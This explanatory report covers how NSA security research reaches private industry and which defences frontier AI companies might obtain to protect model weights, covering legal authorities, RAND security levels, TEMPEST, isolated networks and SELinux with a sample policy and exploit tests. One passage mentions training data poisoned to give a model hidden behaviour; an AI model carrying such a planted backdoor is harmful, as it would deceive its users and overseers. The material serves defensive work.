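# How NSA security research reaches private industry, and what frontier AI companies could receive

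## What the NSA knows about defence and whom it is meant to protect

The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency within the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. It collects signals intelligence from foreign communications and computer systems, and it protects national security systems, the government systems that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. The agency is based at Fort Meade, Maryland, and Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026) estimates that it employs more than 30,000 people. General Joshua Rudd, its director since March 2026, also leads US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks.

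Both jobs teach the agency things about defence that a private company would struggle to learn alone. *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the White House's standing order on intelligence, directs US intelligence agencies to find out the "activities, capabilities, plans, and intentions of foreign powers". When a foreign power runs hacking operations, the NSA's collection can show which organisations the hackers are targeting, which servers they use and which software flaws they exploit. In its cybersecurity review for fiscal 2024, the NSA (2024) reported using such intelligence to tell organisations that intruders had broken into their networks, and to show software makers zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet.

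In 2023 the NSA and industry partners found Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, inside the networks of US critical infrastructure. The group mainly used tools already on the victims' machines, a technique defenders call living off the land, so its activity looked like ordinary administration. The NSA and its partners published a warning that May, then a fuller account of the group's targets and a guide to detecting the technique in 2024. Because industry partners helped find the group, it is unclear from this case how much signals intelligence added.

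The agency also breaks into foreign systems. Tailored Access Operations, a hacking unit that dates from 1997, handles the hardest targets. Infobae reported that the agency dropped the unit's name in 2016 and spread its members across other components, and that Rudd has rebuilt it in recent months. People who break into well-guarded networks learn which defences slow them down. They also have a reason to keep some of that knowledge secret, since the agency can no longer use a flaw for spying if it reports it for repair.

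The NSA's protective work gives it knowledge closer to engineering. The agency makes and distributes the cryptographic keys and codes for US weapons, satellites and military communications. It also tests equipment and sets the requirements that commercial products must meet before an agency may use them in a national security system. In fiscal 2024 it delivered 153,749 tamper-indicating products, which prevent or reveal physical interference with cryptographic equipment, and certified 72 commercial components for use in national security systems. These are the agency's own counts, and they don't measure how many attacks failed as a result. They do indicate the kind of experience it has, which is decades of deciding how to build systems when a foreign state is the expected attacker.

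### The National Manager and the edge of the authority

The agency's authority over other people's defences comes mainly from its director's title of National Manager for National Security Systems. President George H. W. Bush conferred the title in July 1990 through the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990), usually cited as National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42). Under the directive, the National Manager was to examine the government's national security systems for weaknesses that foreign services could exploit, approve the standards and equipment that protect them, and act as the government's focal point for their cryptography. Section 10(d) gave no authority to issue policies or run programmes for the "security of systems other than national security systems".

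President Trump rescinded NSD-42 on 12 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), although much writing on the NSA still cites the older directive. NSPM-12 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 8, President Biden's 2022 memorandum on the same subject. The director of the NSA remains National Manager. Under section 5 of NSPM-12 he advises on incident response, acts as the cryptologic authority for national security systems, assesses how well agencies protect them, and gives agencies technical help on request.

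The National Manager's power to give orders has changed. When national security systems face a substantial threat, he may issue an emergency directive telling the head of an agency to take any lawful action needed to protect a system. In fiscal 2024 the NSA issued eight such directives, along with three binding operational directives on risks it was still monitoring and assessing. NSPM-12 leaves the emergency power with the National Manager but makes the Committee on National Security Systems responsible for issuing directives and standards for all national security systems. The committee is an interagency body with four members and a chair from the National Security Council staff. It had 90 days, until 10 September 2026, to decide which of the National Manager's older binding directives to keep and, where appropriate, turn into its own.

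Under the memorandum, the director keeps his emergency power and gets a clear mandate to assess agencies, but he now has one of four seats on standing rules. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, a White House fact sheet presented the memorandum more broadly, as letting him use "the full technical power of the National Security Agency" to defend these systems.

More important for a private company, the duties that section 5 assigns to the National Manager still all concern national security systems, as they did in 1990. Congress also recognises the role in a statutory note in the U.S. Code's *Information Security* subchapter. The note refers to a National Manager "designated by the President" and applies his requirements to the national security systems of the intelligence agencies. Neither text puts a commercial company's own network under the NSA's protection.

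### Where an ordinary company stands

The U.S. Code (2020) sets two conditions for a system to fall under this authority. First, an agency must use or operate the system, or a contractor or other organisation must do so on an agency's behalf. Second, the system must serve a purpose such as intelligence or cryptologic work, or hold information that the government has formally classified. The standards agency NIST reproduces the statutory definition in its glossary entry for *national security system*. NSD-42 used a similar list, which also covered the command of military forces and equipment that forms part of a weapon.

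The test applies to systems, not companies. If a frontier AI company, one that trains models at or near the highest capability of their time, installs a model on a classified network and runs it there for the Department of War, that installation is a national security system. The cluster on which the company trained the model and the commercial servers that hold its master copy are not, because no agency uses them and the company does not run them on an agency's behalf. The NSA's authority therefore covers the copy on the classified network but not the master copy.

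Even a company that operates national security systems for an agency receives orders indirectly. The National Law Review (2026) advises government contractors that NSPM-12 applies to such companies. But the National Manager addresses an emergency directive to the head of the agency, and the directive can cover systems that someone else runs for that agency. In practice the company would hear of it from its customer.

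The NSA has a looser connection to the defence industrial base, the companies that do work for the Department of War. It counts more than 100,000 of these companies and lists them among those it defends. Much of the department's sensitive but unclassified information sits on the companies' own networks, and the NSA offers qualifying companies free services to protect it. Belonging to the defence industrial base does not make a company's network a national security system, or oblige the NSA to protect anything else the company keeps there.

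Any other company has to read what the NSA publishes or ask for help. The agency published 43 cybersecurity reports in fiscal 2024, most of them jointly with other agencies or foreign allies. Section 5(f) of NSPM-12 permits the National Manager to work with the private sector, but only to carry out the responsibilities that the memorandum assigns, which concern national security systems. An AI company that wants help guarding its commercial servers therefore needs a different basis.

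President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) told the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director, acting through the agency's AI Security Center, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. It gave them 120 days, until 3 October. The help may include threat intelligence, vetting of staff, joint research and technical support like that for defence contractors. The wording is permissive, however, so the NSA cannot order an AI company to fix its commercial network. A company cannot compel the NSA to help it either, because section 7 rules out any right enforceable in court.

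### Who does the defensive work

For many years the NSA's protective work belonged to its Information Assurance Directorate, which was separate from the directorate that collected signals intelligence. A reorganisation called NSA21 merged the two in 2016. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers,' including cyber and AI* that current and former officials still regard the merger as a failure that added bureaucratic confusion. In 2019 the agency set up a Cybersecurity Directorate, which brought its cryptographers, vulnerability analysts and defensive operators together with foreign signals intelligence under a single head. In 2024 that head was also Deputy National Manager. Most of the programmes that companies deal with today developed in or around this directorate.

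The arrangement is changing again. In early September 2026 Rudd told the workforce that the agency would form five mission centres, for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak's unnamed sources said the centres would replace the existing directorates, but Infobae reported that it was unclear whether they would replace existing divisions or overlap with them. Matishak also found that the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, through which defence companies get most of the agency's help, was unsettled. A former official expected the new centres to reach full capability by January 2027.

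Paul Nakasone, who directed the agency from 2018 to 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI, called the overhaul "probably necessary" at a conference on 6 October, according to *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026). He added that its success would depend on how the agency carried it out. A company that opens talks with the agency this autumn may find that the office it is dealing with has a new name or a new chief by the new year. The legal authority is more stable because the President gave it to the director rather than to any directorate.

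### Secrecy, and what AI companies have to guard

Much of what the NSA knows is classified. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels of classification according to the harm a leak could do. Leaking Confidential information could cause damage to national security, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. Intelligence that might expose a source or method is often also marked Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which limits it to people the government has admitted to a particular compartment.

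A clearance is a government finding that a person, or a company's facility, may receive classified information up to a given level. Getting one takes time, and under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person may see only the classified information that a task requires. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for one contract is not entitled to see a Top Secret report about attacks on her own employer unless an official decides that she needs it. Otherwise, the agency can give her only a version rewritten so that it no longer reveals how anyone obtained the information. This sanitised intelligence loses detail, sometimes including what a defender wanted most.

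The same limits apply to the sharing of rules. NSPM-12 orders the Committee on National Security Systems to keep a shared online workspace on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret/SCI networks, but it guarantees access only to owners and operators of national security systems. A company that has no such system is not guaranteed access even to the unclassified part.

What a frontier AI company most needs to protect is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training can cost a fortune, but the finished weights are files, and whoever copies them has the model. Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, sorted the protection of weights into five security levels by the attacker that each could probably stop:

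- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional but opportunistic attackers, who put moderate effort into any one target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations.
- SL5: the operations to which the most capable of those organisations give top priority.

Companies can buy a good deal of help against attackers at the lower security levels, but at SL4 and SL5 the thief is a foreign intelligence service. AI companies approached the NSA because it studies such services and does comparable work itself.

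Four routes have carried the agency's defensive knowledge to private industry, and something different moves along each:

- SELinux, a set of access controls that the NSA built for the Linux operating system, carries code.
- Commercial Solutions for Classified, a programme for protecting classified data with layers of commercial products, carries requirements.
- The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence companies and their service providers, carries intelligence.
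- The Enduring Security Framework, a working group of officials and industry experts, carries briefings.

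## Working out which know-how a frontier AI company lacks

Before a company approaches the NSA, it should work out which pieces of knowledge it lacks and describe each one precisely enough that an official can agree, refuse or name someone else to ask. A request to "help us reach SL5" covers dozens of things. Some are free to download, some belong to other agencies, and some are held by the NSA, which would need a reason to share them. The easiest reply to such a request is a list of published guidance, which the company probably already has.

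Defensive know-how comes in seven kinds:

- Designs and code: something engineers can build from or run, such as an access-control system.
- Configuration and product requirements: which products are strong enough, and how to set them up.
- Threat intelligence: who is trying to get in, what they want and which servers they use.
- Unpublished vulnerabilities: flaws in the company's equipment or software that the maker has not fixed.
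- Attack technique: how a capable intelligence service gets past a given defence, for example by taking data off a network that has no outside connection.
- Testing methods: ways to find out whether a defence works, from laboratory measurements of a shielded room to a mock break-in.
- Vetting of staff: ways to judge whether a person can be trusted near the weights.

These kinds of know-how differ in how long they stay useful and in how much the NSA loses by sharing them. A design for a shielded room can serve for decades, while a warning that names an attacker's server may be out of date a week later because the attacker has abandoned it. The agency can often publish a design without exposing any operation, but an attack technique or a flaw may stop working for the agency once it is shared. A company can therefore expect the NSA to answer questions about designs and requirements more readily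 than questions about attacks. For vetting, the main thing a company lacks is access to government records, which none of the four routes provides.

### An invented laboratory

The later sections use an invented AI company as an example, and all its figures are assumed. It has two data centres and 3,000 staff, including 60 engineers who run the storage of model weights. Many of the staff are not US citizens, and some of the investors are foreign. Its largest model takes up 2 terabytes, and the company wants SL5 protection.

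The laboratory can find a first gap without government help by comparing itself with the benchmarks that RAND (2024) published for each security level. At SL3, a company should have a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of its headcount, whichever is larger, which here means 150. No more than 50 people may work directly with the weights, on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may be able to copy them. If all 60 storage engineers can do both, the laboratory exceeds the first limit by ten people and has three times as many people as the second allows. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. Either way, the laboratory can start by removing permissions, which doesn't require access to anyone's secrets.

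### What SL5 requires and how much of it is public

Each of RAND's levels includes the ones below it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, six of them government security specialists, to write them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since turned part of the top level into engineering requirements. The draft was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, and covers only the measures that take years to prepare. It cites a document for most requirements, so it also indicates what a company can read today.

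**Isolated networks.** At SL5, RAND would keep every copy of the weights either on a network with no outside connection or inside a tamper-proof device that can run the model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no working example of such a device. Several people must approve any data leaving the isolated network, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 40 months to remove the invented laboratory's 2-terabyte model. But RAND advises companies setting such limits to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, the theft would take four months or less, so the laboratory would want a lower cap, which it can calculate from its own models.

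Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in enclaves, each confined to one building, with outgoing connections physically too slow to carry a model away. Enclaves at different sites may not connect directly, so large transfers between them travel on encrypted physical media. The laboratory could still link the rest of its isolated network between the two data centres, but it would need two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, with cryptographic modules validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the public US standard. The two-supplier rule comes from a public NSA handbook for Commercial Solutions for Classified.

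The NSA certifies Type 1 encryption devices to a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get them. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether Level 3 devices would suffice against an SL5 attacker, or whether any long-distance link can be made safe enough. The laboratory can ask the NSA both questions without asking how Type 1 equipment works.

**One-way and filtered links.** An isolated network still needs to take in data and send out results. For SL4, RAND suggests sending security logs through data diodes, which pass data in one direction only. Every connection between the weights and the outside must also go through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. NIST's public catalogue of security controls describes how to filter traffic between networks of different sensitivity, and notes that high-assurance guards, the strongest kind of filter,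 are generally not available as ordinary commercial products.

The NSA has its own rules for links between networks of different classification, known as "Raise the Bar". Thiergart and colleagues do not list them among their references, so the laboratory should ask which parts it may have. Even a perfect filter design would leave a problem peculiar to AI, because training data can contain poisoned examples planted to give a model hidden behaviour. The draft standard holds all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening, but it acknowledges that no available screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. It is unclear whether the NSA has anything better.

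**Secure rooms and leaking signals.** Computers and cables give off faint electromagnetic signals that an eavesdropper can sometimes use to recover data. The US government uses the name TEMPEST for both this problem and the defences against it. The government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building that meets Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). RAND calls for equivalent protection for model weights at Security Level 5 (SL5).

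Thiergart and colleagues link to official copies of the directive, its main standards and a detailed 2020 technical specification for construction. These documents cover walls, soundproofing, doors and alarms. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is not locked up, and within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. The laboratory could give most of this to a builder now. RAND cautions that the public specification covers only some of what is relevant, and tells companies to consult government bodies for the rest.

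RAND does not think the government needs to accredit the building. Thiergart and colleagues would let the company's chief security officer certify it, but they leave open whether self-certification gives real assurance.

The TEMPEST standards are harder to get. Public copies carry redactions, and Thiergart and colleagues link to private websites for two of the NSA documents they rely on, a 1992 memorandum on laboratory tests and a specification for shielded enclosures. The specification calls for 100 decibels of attenuation between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether racks of AI chips need the full figure, or which TEMPEST zone applies to the rooms. Shielding two data centres more heavily than necessary would waste a lot of money. The NSA could recommend a figure without explaining how anyone would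 collect the signals.

**Hardware supply chain.** An attacker who alters a chip in the factory can bypass the defences built on it. NIST's public guidance, SP 800-161, covers supplier inventories, counterfeit checks and physical inspection, and Thiergart and colleagues adopt it directly. They also recommend that the buyer test a sample of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models, before accepting delivery, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned code.

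At SL5, RAND would allow outside hardware only if a very well-informed source recommends it, and it suggests that the national security community could supply a short list of trusted providers. A company could not compile the same list, because it cannot see what intelligence agencies know about a supplier. It also cannot use the Trusted Foundry programme, through which the government arranges trusted chip manufacture, unless it is doing government contract work.

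**Confidential computing** keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a processor, which even the machine's administrator cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Chip companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. Thiergart and colleagues found that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depended on the host computer's main processor, and that commercial designs did not try to resist physical attack. Designers have to add such protections before they finalise a chip, so the laboratory needs to talk to its suppliers years ahead.

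The government may have more to offer on physical tampering. Sella Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the government has not shared some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive, and proposes that agencies license or release what they can. RAND's report, of which Nevo was the lead author, recommends getting specialised advice from national security agencies on tamper-proof enclosures. However, a request that copied the report's wording would fail, because the report specifies Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

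**Insider defence.** From SL3 up, RAND calls for extensive screening every six months for staff with access to the weights. At SL5 nobody, however trusted, may work on the system alone. Companies can read public guides to insider-threat programmes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency, and from the National Insider Threat Task Force.

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. Staff would fill in a private version of the SF-86, the government's background questionnaire. The researchers consider this system the strongest substitute for government clearances that a private company can manage, but accept that it may not be enough. The company can check only sources it may lawfully use, and laws in California and Illinois could limit how closely it monitors staff. The researchers also have no settled way to screen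 non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, which would affect much of the hypothetical laboratory's workforce.

In October 2026 the authorities arrested a software engineer at OpenAI, a Saudi national, on allegations that he had hidden a sophisticated recording device in an office used for confidential meetings (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). The allegations remain unproven. Any company can pay specialists to sweep its rooms for such devices, and RAND already expects regular sweeps at SL3, but companies cannot search government files to find out whether a foreign intelligence service has approached a job applicant.

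Good control of the weights would not stop this kind of leak either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, notes that these techniques can escape through conversations or a glimpsed screen. The experts consulted for the study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

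**Testing and warning.** Companies can hire red teams, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission, but Nevo argues that commercial teams cannot reproduce the most advanced state techniques. He wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to run quarterly exercises using zero-day exploits, physical break-ins and deception of staff. He also wants the NSA's Joint Federated Assurance Center, working with CISA, to teach companies its methods for auditing source code and compiled programs. Some AI companies' codebases run to billions of lines, too many for people to read. Finally, he proposes regular and emergency intelligence reports on attempts to steal or sabotage AI systems.

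| Need | Public version | Restricted remainder | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network, links between sites | NIST controls, FIPS 140-3, the NSA's two-supplier rule | Type 1 encryption devices, for the government and its contractors | Commercial Solutions for Classified requirements; a government contract for Type 1 |
| One-way and filtered links | NIST controls, RAND's benchmark | Any unreleased parts of "Raise the Bar"; high-assurance guards | Direct technical request to the NSA |
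| Secure rooms | ICD 705, its standards and technical specification | Some specifications for Top Secret/SCI protection | Government security advisers; private certification meanwhile |
| Leaking signals | Redacted TEMPEST documents, enclosure specification | Removed passages; advice on zones and shielding | Direct technical request to the NSA |
| Hardware supply chain | NIST SP 800-161 | Intelligence on suppliers; Trusted Foundry | Sanitised advice or briefings; a government contract for Trusted Foundry |
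| Confidential computing | Chip makers' papers, published research | Some government anti-tamper technology | Chip makers first, then a government licence |
| Software assurance | Open code such as SELinux, commercial auditing | Some government audit methods | Release of code or methods by the NSA |
| Insider defence | CISA and task force guides, private background checks | Government records and investigations | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
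| Threat warning | Published advisories | Classified reports on attackers | Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, Enduring Security Framework |
| Testing against state attackers | Commercial red teams | State techniques and unpublished flaws | Government red team, by agreement |

The table describes what is available in principle. The NSA may not have agreed to offer any of it to an AI company.

### Turning a gap into a request

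The hypothetical laboratory should put one gap in each request. A request for "advice on TEMPEST" is likely to get a link to a website. The laboratory should instead explain that it plans to shield racks of accelerators against an SL5 attacker, has read the enclosure specification, and cannot tell whether it needs the full 100 decibels. It should then ask for a recommended figure, say who will receive the answer and which clearances they hold, and state whether an unclassified reply would do. An unclassified reply would do for most engineering questions, and some of the engineers who need the answer may be people the government will never clear.

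Some of these requests should not go to the NSA. RAND suggests vetting investors with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's guidelines on foreign ownership and control of companies. Nevo proposes that the same agency work with CISA on staff screening, and that the Commerce Department map the hardware supply chain. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the June 2026 memorandum also covers the data centres that power frontier models. The memorandum did not move the other agencies' specialist knowledge into the NSA.

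The written request also helps an official or overseer judge the help the company receives. If the reply adds nothing to the public version, the company has received reassurance at most. Another bad sign is a series of briefings after which no engineer changes a setting, a purchase or a design. This can be the company's fault, if it asked for knowledge when it really lacked a budget or a decision from its executives.

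### How much useful knowledge is still secret?

People who study AI security disagree about the value of the table's third column. Some think no company can withstand a top-priority state operation without knowledge held by the NSA and its sister agencies. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that companies lack the government's "unique tools, authorities, and resources". RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

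RAND's list of attack methods contains the most direct evidence for this view. The researchers looked for a documented real-world use of each method. For a few advanced methods they found none, and relied instead on several experts who said states had used them. If those experts were right, some relevant attack knowledge was not public in 2024. But outsiders can't check the experts' claims, or tell whether SL5's ordinary measures would stop those attacks anyway.

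On the other view, most of the gap is engineering and money. RAND excluded measures that needed novel research or might prove infeasible, so its list is mainly things people know how to attempt but have not built or paid for. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their requirements almost entirely from public documents. Nevo wants government help in many areas, but he puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres in the tens of billions of dollars. He also argues that companies underinvest because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft, and because they fear falling behind rivals who spend less on security.

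When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. A company at that level still lacks many defences that it could buy or build without secret know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the measures at their two lowest levels match good industry practice. They thought companies might need government help only at the top two levels, for things such as vetting to government standards.

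Knowledge has also begun to flow from the companies to the agency. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that in late 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to strengthen their encryption after frontier AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other government offices said the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. In WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that companies had been briefed on something important and could not yet give all the details. So some useful knowledge is secret, but in this case AI companies found it first.

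The evidence suggests that the balance differs by kind of know-how. The engineering view fits designs and product requirements better, because the public documents are detailed and the unanswered questions are narrow. The NSA has a clearer advantage in threat intelligence, unpublished flaws and attack technique, because of its own spying. Neither view fits vetting well, because there the company mostly lacks legal access to records, which neither more engineers nor a technical briefing would give it.

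It is also possible that no amount of sharing would be enough. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

To narrow the dispute, the government could build one of the small pilot facilities Nevo proposes, which would run models without training them. It could use only public specifications and have an NSA-led red team attack the facility. If the team got in mainly through known flaws and careless configuration, companies would need money and engineers more than secrets. The case for sharing classified knowledge would be much stronger if the team relied on methods the builders could not have read about. Those methods would probably stay classified, but an overseer with the right clearance could count the break-ins of each kind.

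## SELinux, a security design released as open code

Security-Enhanced Linux, or SELinux, is the oldest of the four routes. It adds mandatory access control (access rules that users and programs cannot change) to Linux, the free operating system used in most large data centres and every Android phone. The NSA published the code in December 2000. Anyone can download, read and alter it without a clearance, and an AI company that runs its clusters on Linux probably already has a copy, though it may not be switched on.

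Adoption was slow. About four years passed before a large vendor turned SELinux on by default, and almost fourteen before Android enforced it fully.

### The research behind it

Ordinary Linux uses discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who may read it. A program can do whatever the person who started it can do, and the administrator's account, root, can override nearly every restriction. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a service running as root can therefore take control of the machine.

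NSA researchers Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues (1998) argued in *The Inevitability of Failure* that security efforts at the time rested on a "flawed assumption" that applications could be secure on the mainstream operating systems then in use. An encryption program, for example, cannot protect its keys if the operating system lets another program read them.

The agency was already working on an alternative. According to Loscocco and Smalley's *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* (2000), it developed the design with a contractor, Secure Computing Corporation, and tried it in two research operating systems, Mach and Fluke. Researchers at the University of Utah joined the work, and Spencer, Smalley and colleagues published the result at an open conference as *The Flask Security Architecture* (1999). They wanted a system that could set access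 rights in fine detail, control how those rights spread from one program to another, and take back rights already granted.

Flask uses type enforcement. Every running process has a label called a domain, and every file, device or network socket has a label called a type. A policy lists what each domain may do to each type, and the system refuses anything not on the list, even when the process runs as root.

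Flask also keeps the policy apart from the code that enforces it. A separate module holds the rules and makes each decision, and the parts of the operating system that handle files and processes enforce it. *The Flask security architecture* (Reid, 2019) describes this as separating mechanism from policy. Older mandatory access control systems usually had one policy built in, the military hierarchy of clearances and classifications, which was of little use to most businesses. Loscocco and Smalley blamed the limitations of such systems for keeping mandatory access control out of mainstream products. With Flask, a phone maker and an intelligence agency can run the same code under different rules. This separation probably also made publication easier, since publishing the code doesn't reveal the rules the NSA applies to its own computers.

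Few people outside research used Mach or Fluke. The NSA created SELinux by moving Flask to Linux, expressly to pass the technology to a larger community of developers and users. It also ran a public mailing list for developers, where it invited patches and "constructive criticism".

### The Linux developers ask for something more general

NSA developers presented SELinux at the 2001 Linux Kernel Summit, a meeting of the people who write the core of the operating system. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what enters the kernel, also had access controls from several other projects to consider. According to *Linux Security Module Framework*, a paper on the design that followed, he lacked the expertise in security policy to choose among them. He said instead that he would consider a general framework on which any project could build, according to *Linux Security Modules*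 in the Linux kernel documentation.

The framework became Linux Security Modules (LSM). It places hooks throughout the kernel, where the kernel checks with whichever security module is in use before carrying out an operation. The hooks had to be simple and efficient, change little of the existing code, and favour no particular security model. Wright and Cowan (2002) described the design at a security conference in *Linux Security Modules*. Both worked for WireX, a company with a competing access-control product, so the shared interface also gave WireX's work a way into the kernel. That product later became AppArmor, which Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, now supports.

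The NSA and its partners rewrote SELinux to use the hooks, and it was merged into the main kernel in August 2003. In exchange for giving up the chance to make its design the only one, the agency got SELinux into the standard kernel, where other people's changes were less likely to break it. According to a Linux Foundation biography of the developer Casey Schaufler, he founded a competing module, Smack, in 2006 after a heated debate with the SELinux developers.

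### Red Hat and Android turn it on

Being in the kernel made SELinux available, but Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses and governments, did much of the work that made it usable. An early attempt in its free Fedora system confined nearly everything and broke too many ordinary programs. Red Hat then switched to a "targeted" policy, which confined only a limited set of exposed services. It turned that policy on by default in Fedora Core 3 in late 2004 and in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 in February 2005. Government buyers' security requirements gave the company a commercial reason to persist.

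SELinux reached Android in a similar way. *The Case for Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (Smalley, 2012) cited a growing wish to use mobile devices across the US government. The NSA needed safer phones for its own customers and could not expect to build a popular phone itself. The SE Android project therefore adapted SELinux to Android and gave Google the code.

Google invited a submission three days after the NSA released the code in January 2012 (Smalley, 2014). Samsung began working with the agency that March, and in February 2013 it announced that Knox, its security product for business phones, would include the work. In July 2013, Android 4.3 shipped with SELinux in permissive mode, which records actions that break the policy but doesn't block them. Android's developers could use those records to find missing rules before anyone's phone stopped working. Android 4.4 enforced the rules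 for a few critical services in October 2013, and Android 5.0 did so for the whole system in late 2014.

### A policy for one directory of weights

The invented laboratory could use type enforcement to let a single service, here called *modelserver*, read its model weights. This simplified policy follows the style of a sample for a Bluetooth service in Smalley and Craig (2013), in *Security Enhanced (SE) Android*:

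```
type weights, file_type;
type modelserver, domain;
type modelserver_exec, exec_type, file_type;
init_daemon_domain(modelserver)

allow modelserver weights:dir  { search open read getattr };
allow modelserver weights:file { open read getattr };

neverallow { domain -modelserver } weights:file { read relabelfrom };
```

The three *type* lines create labels for the weight files, the running service and the service's program file. The next line uses a ready-made rule that puts the service into its own domain when the machine starts it. The lines after that give the service the two permissions it needs, to look through the directory and to read the files. A separate labelling file, not shown, attaches the *weights* label to everything in the directory.

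The *neverallow* line takes effect only when the policy is compiled. Compilation fails if any other rule lets another domain read the weights or change their label. On a real system the first build would probably fail, since programs that start the machine or label its files often have very broad permissions. The laboratory would then have to decide whether each program needs those permissions.

Suppose an attacker takes over a backup program that runs as root in a domain called *backup*, and tries to open a weight file. Linux first checks its ordinary permissions, which allow root through. SELinux then looks for a rule that lets *backup* search a directory labelled *weights*. There is none, so the program gets a "permission denied" error, and the kernel logs the refused action and the labels of the program and the directory. If someone later allowed *backup* to search the directory by mistake,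 the program still couldn't open the files, because that requires a separate permission it lacks.

An attacker with a root process could try to get around the rule by switching SELinux to permissive mode, loading a new policy, reading the raw disk, inserting code into the kernel or attaching a debugger to *modelserver*. The policy has to deny *backup* all of these actions. These restrictions don't protect the weights if the attacker takes over *modelserver* itself, because that service may read them. The laboratory would need further rules on where *modelserver* can send data.

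Red Hat's default policy would not give the same result, because an administrator who logs in as root normally gets an almost unrestricted domain. Adding a short policy like this one might stop a compromised web server but not the administrator. If the laboratory confined administrators' logins too, its 60 storage engineers could keep maintaining the machines without being able to read the weights. Anyone able to change the policy or start a machine with SELinux off could restore that access, so they would still count towards RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy weights.

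### What it stopped in tests

The 2013 paper provides the most detailed early evidence. Smalley and Craig, both at the NSA, tested seven published exploits that gave an attacker root access to Android phones. They had based their policy on Android's normal behaviour and written it before reading about any of the exploits, so they could not have fitted the rules to the attacks.

| Exploit | Flaw it used | Result with SELinux |
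|---|---|---|
| GingerBreak | A storage service running as root trusted messages from any program | Blocked at several points |
| Exploid | The same kind of mistake in a service that manages devices | Blocked in at least two ways |
| Zimperlich | The process that starts apps did not check that it had given up root | App ran as root with an ordinary app's permissions |
| RageAgainstTheCage | The same mistake in Android's debugging service | Root shell with ordinary permissions |
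| KillingInTheNameOf | A memory flaw let an app rewrite system settings | Blocked |
| psneuter | Another memory flaw made the settings unreadable | Attack on the settings worked, but the resulting shell stayed confined |
| mempodroid | A kernel flaw let an app overwrite a root program's memory | Blocked, after a change to the policy |

Each time the policy stopped the GingerBreak exploit, the researchers added the missing permission and let it continue. They assumed that a skilled attacker might have found another way past. The exploit eventually produced a shell running as root, but the shell had no more power than the program that launched it.

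Mempodroid is a weaker test of a policy written in advance than the other six. Under the original policy, the exploit overwrote the program's memory, though it gained no extra privileges. The same policy stopped that program from doing its proper job, so the researchers wrote new rules for it and changed its code. SELinux blocked the exploit completely only after those changes.

Smalley and Craig also examined three flaws in ordinary apps. Skype, Lookout Mobile Security and the Opera browser had left private files open for any other app to read or change. SELinux kept other apps out, whatever permissions the developers had set, because the policy gave each app's files a separate category.

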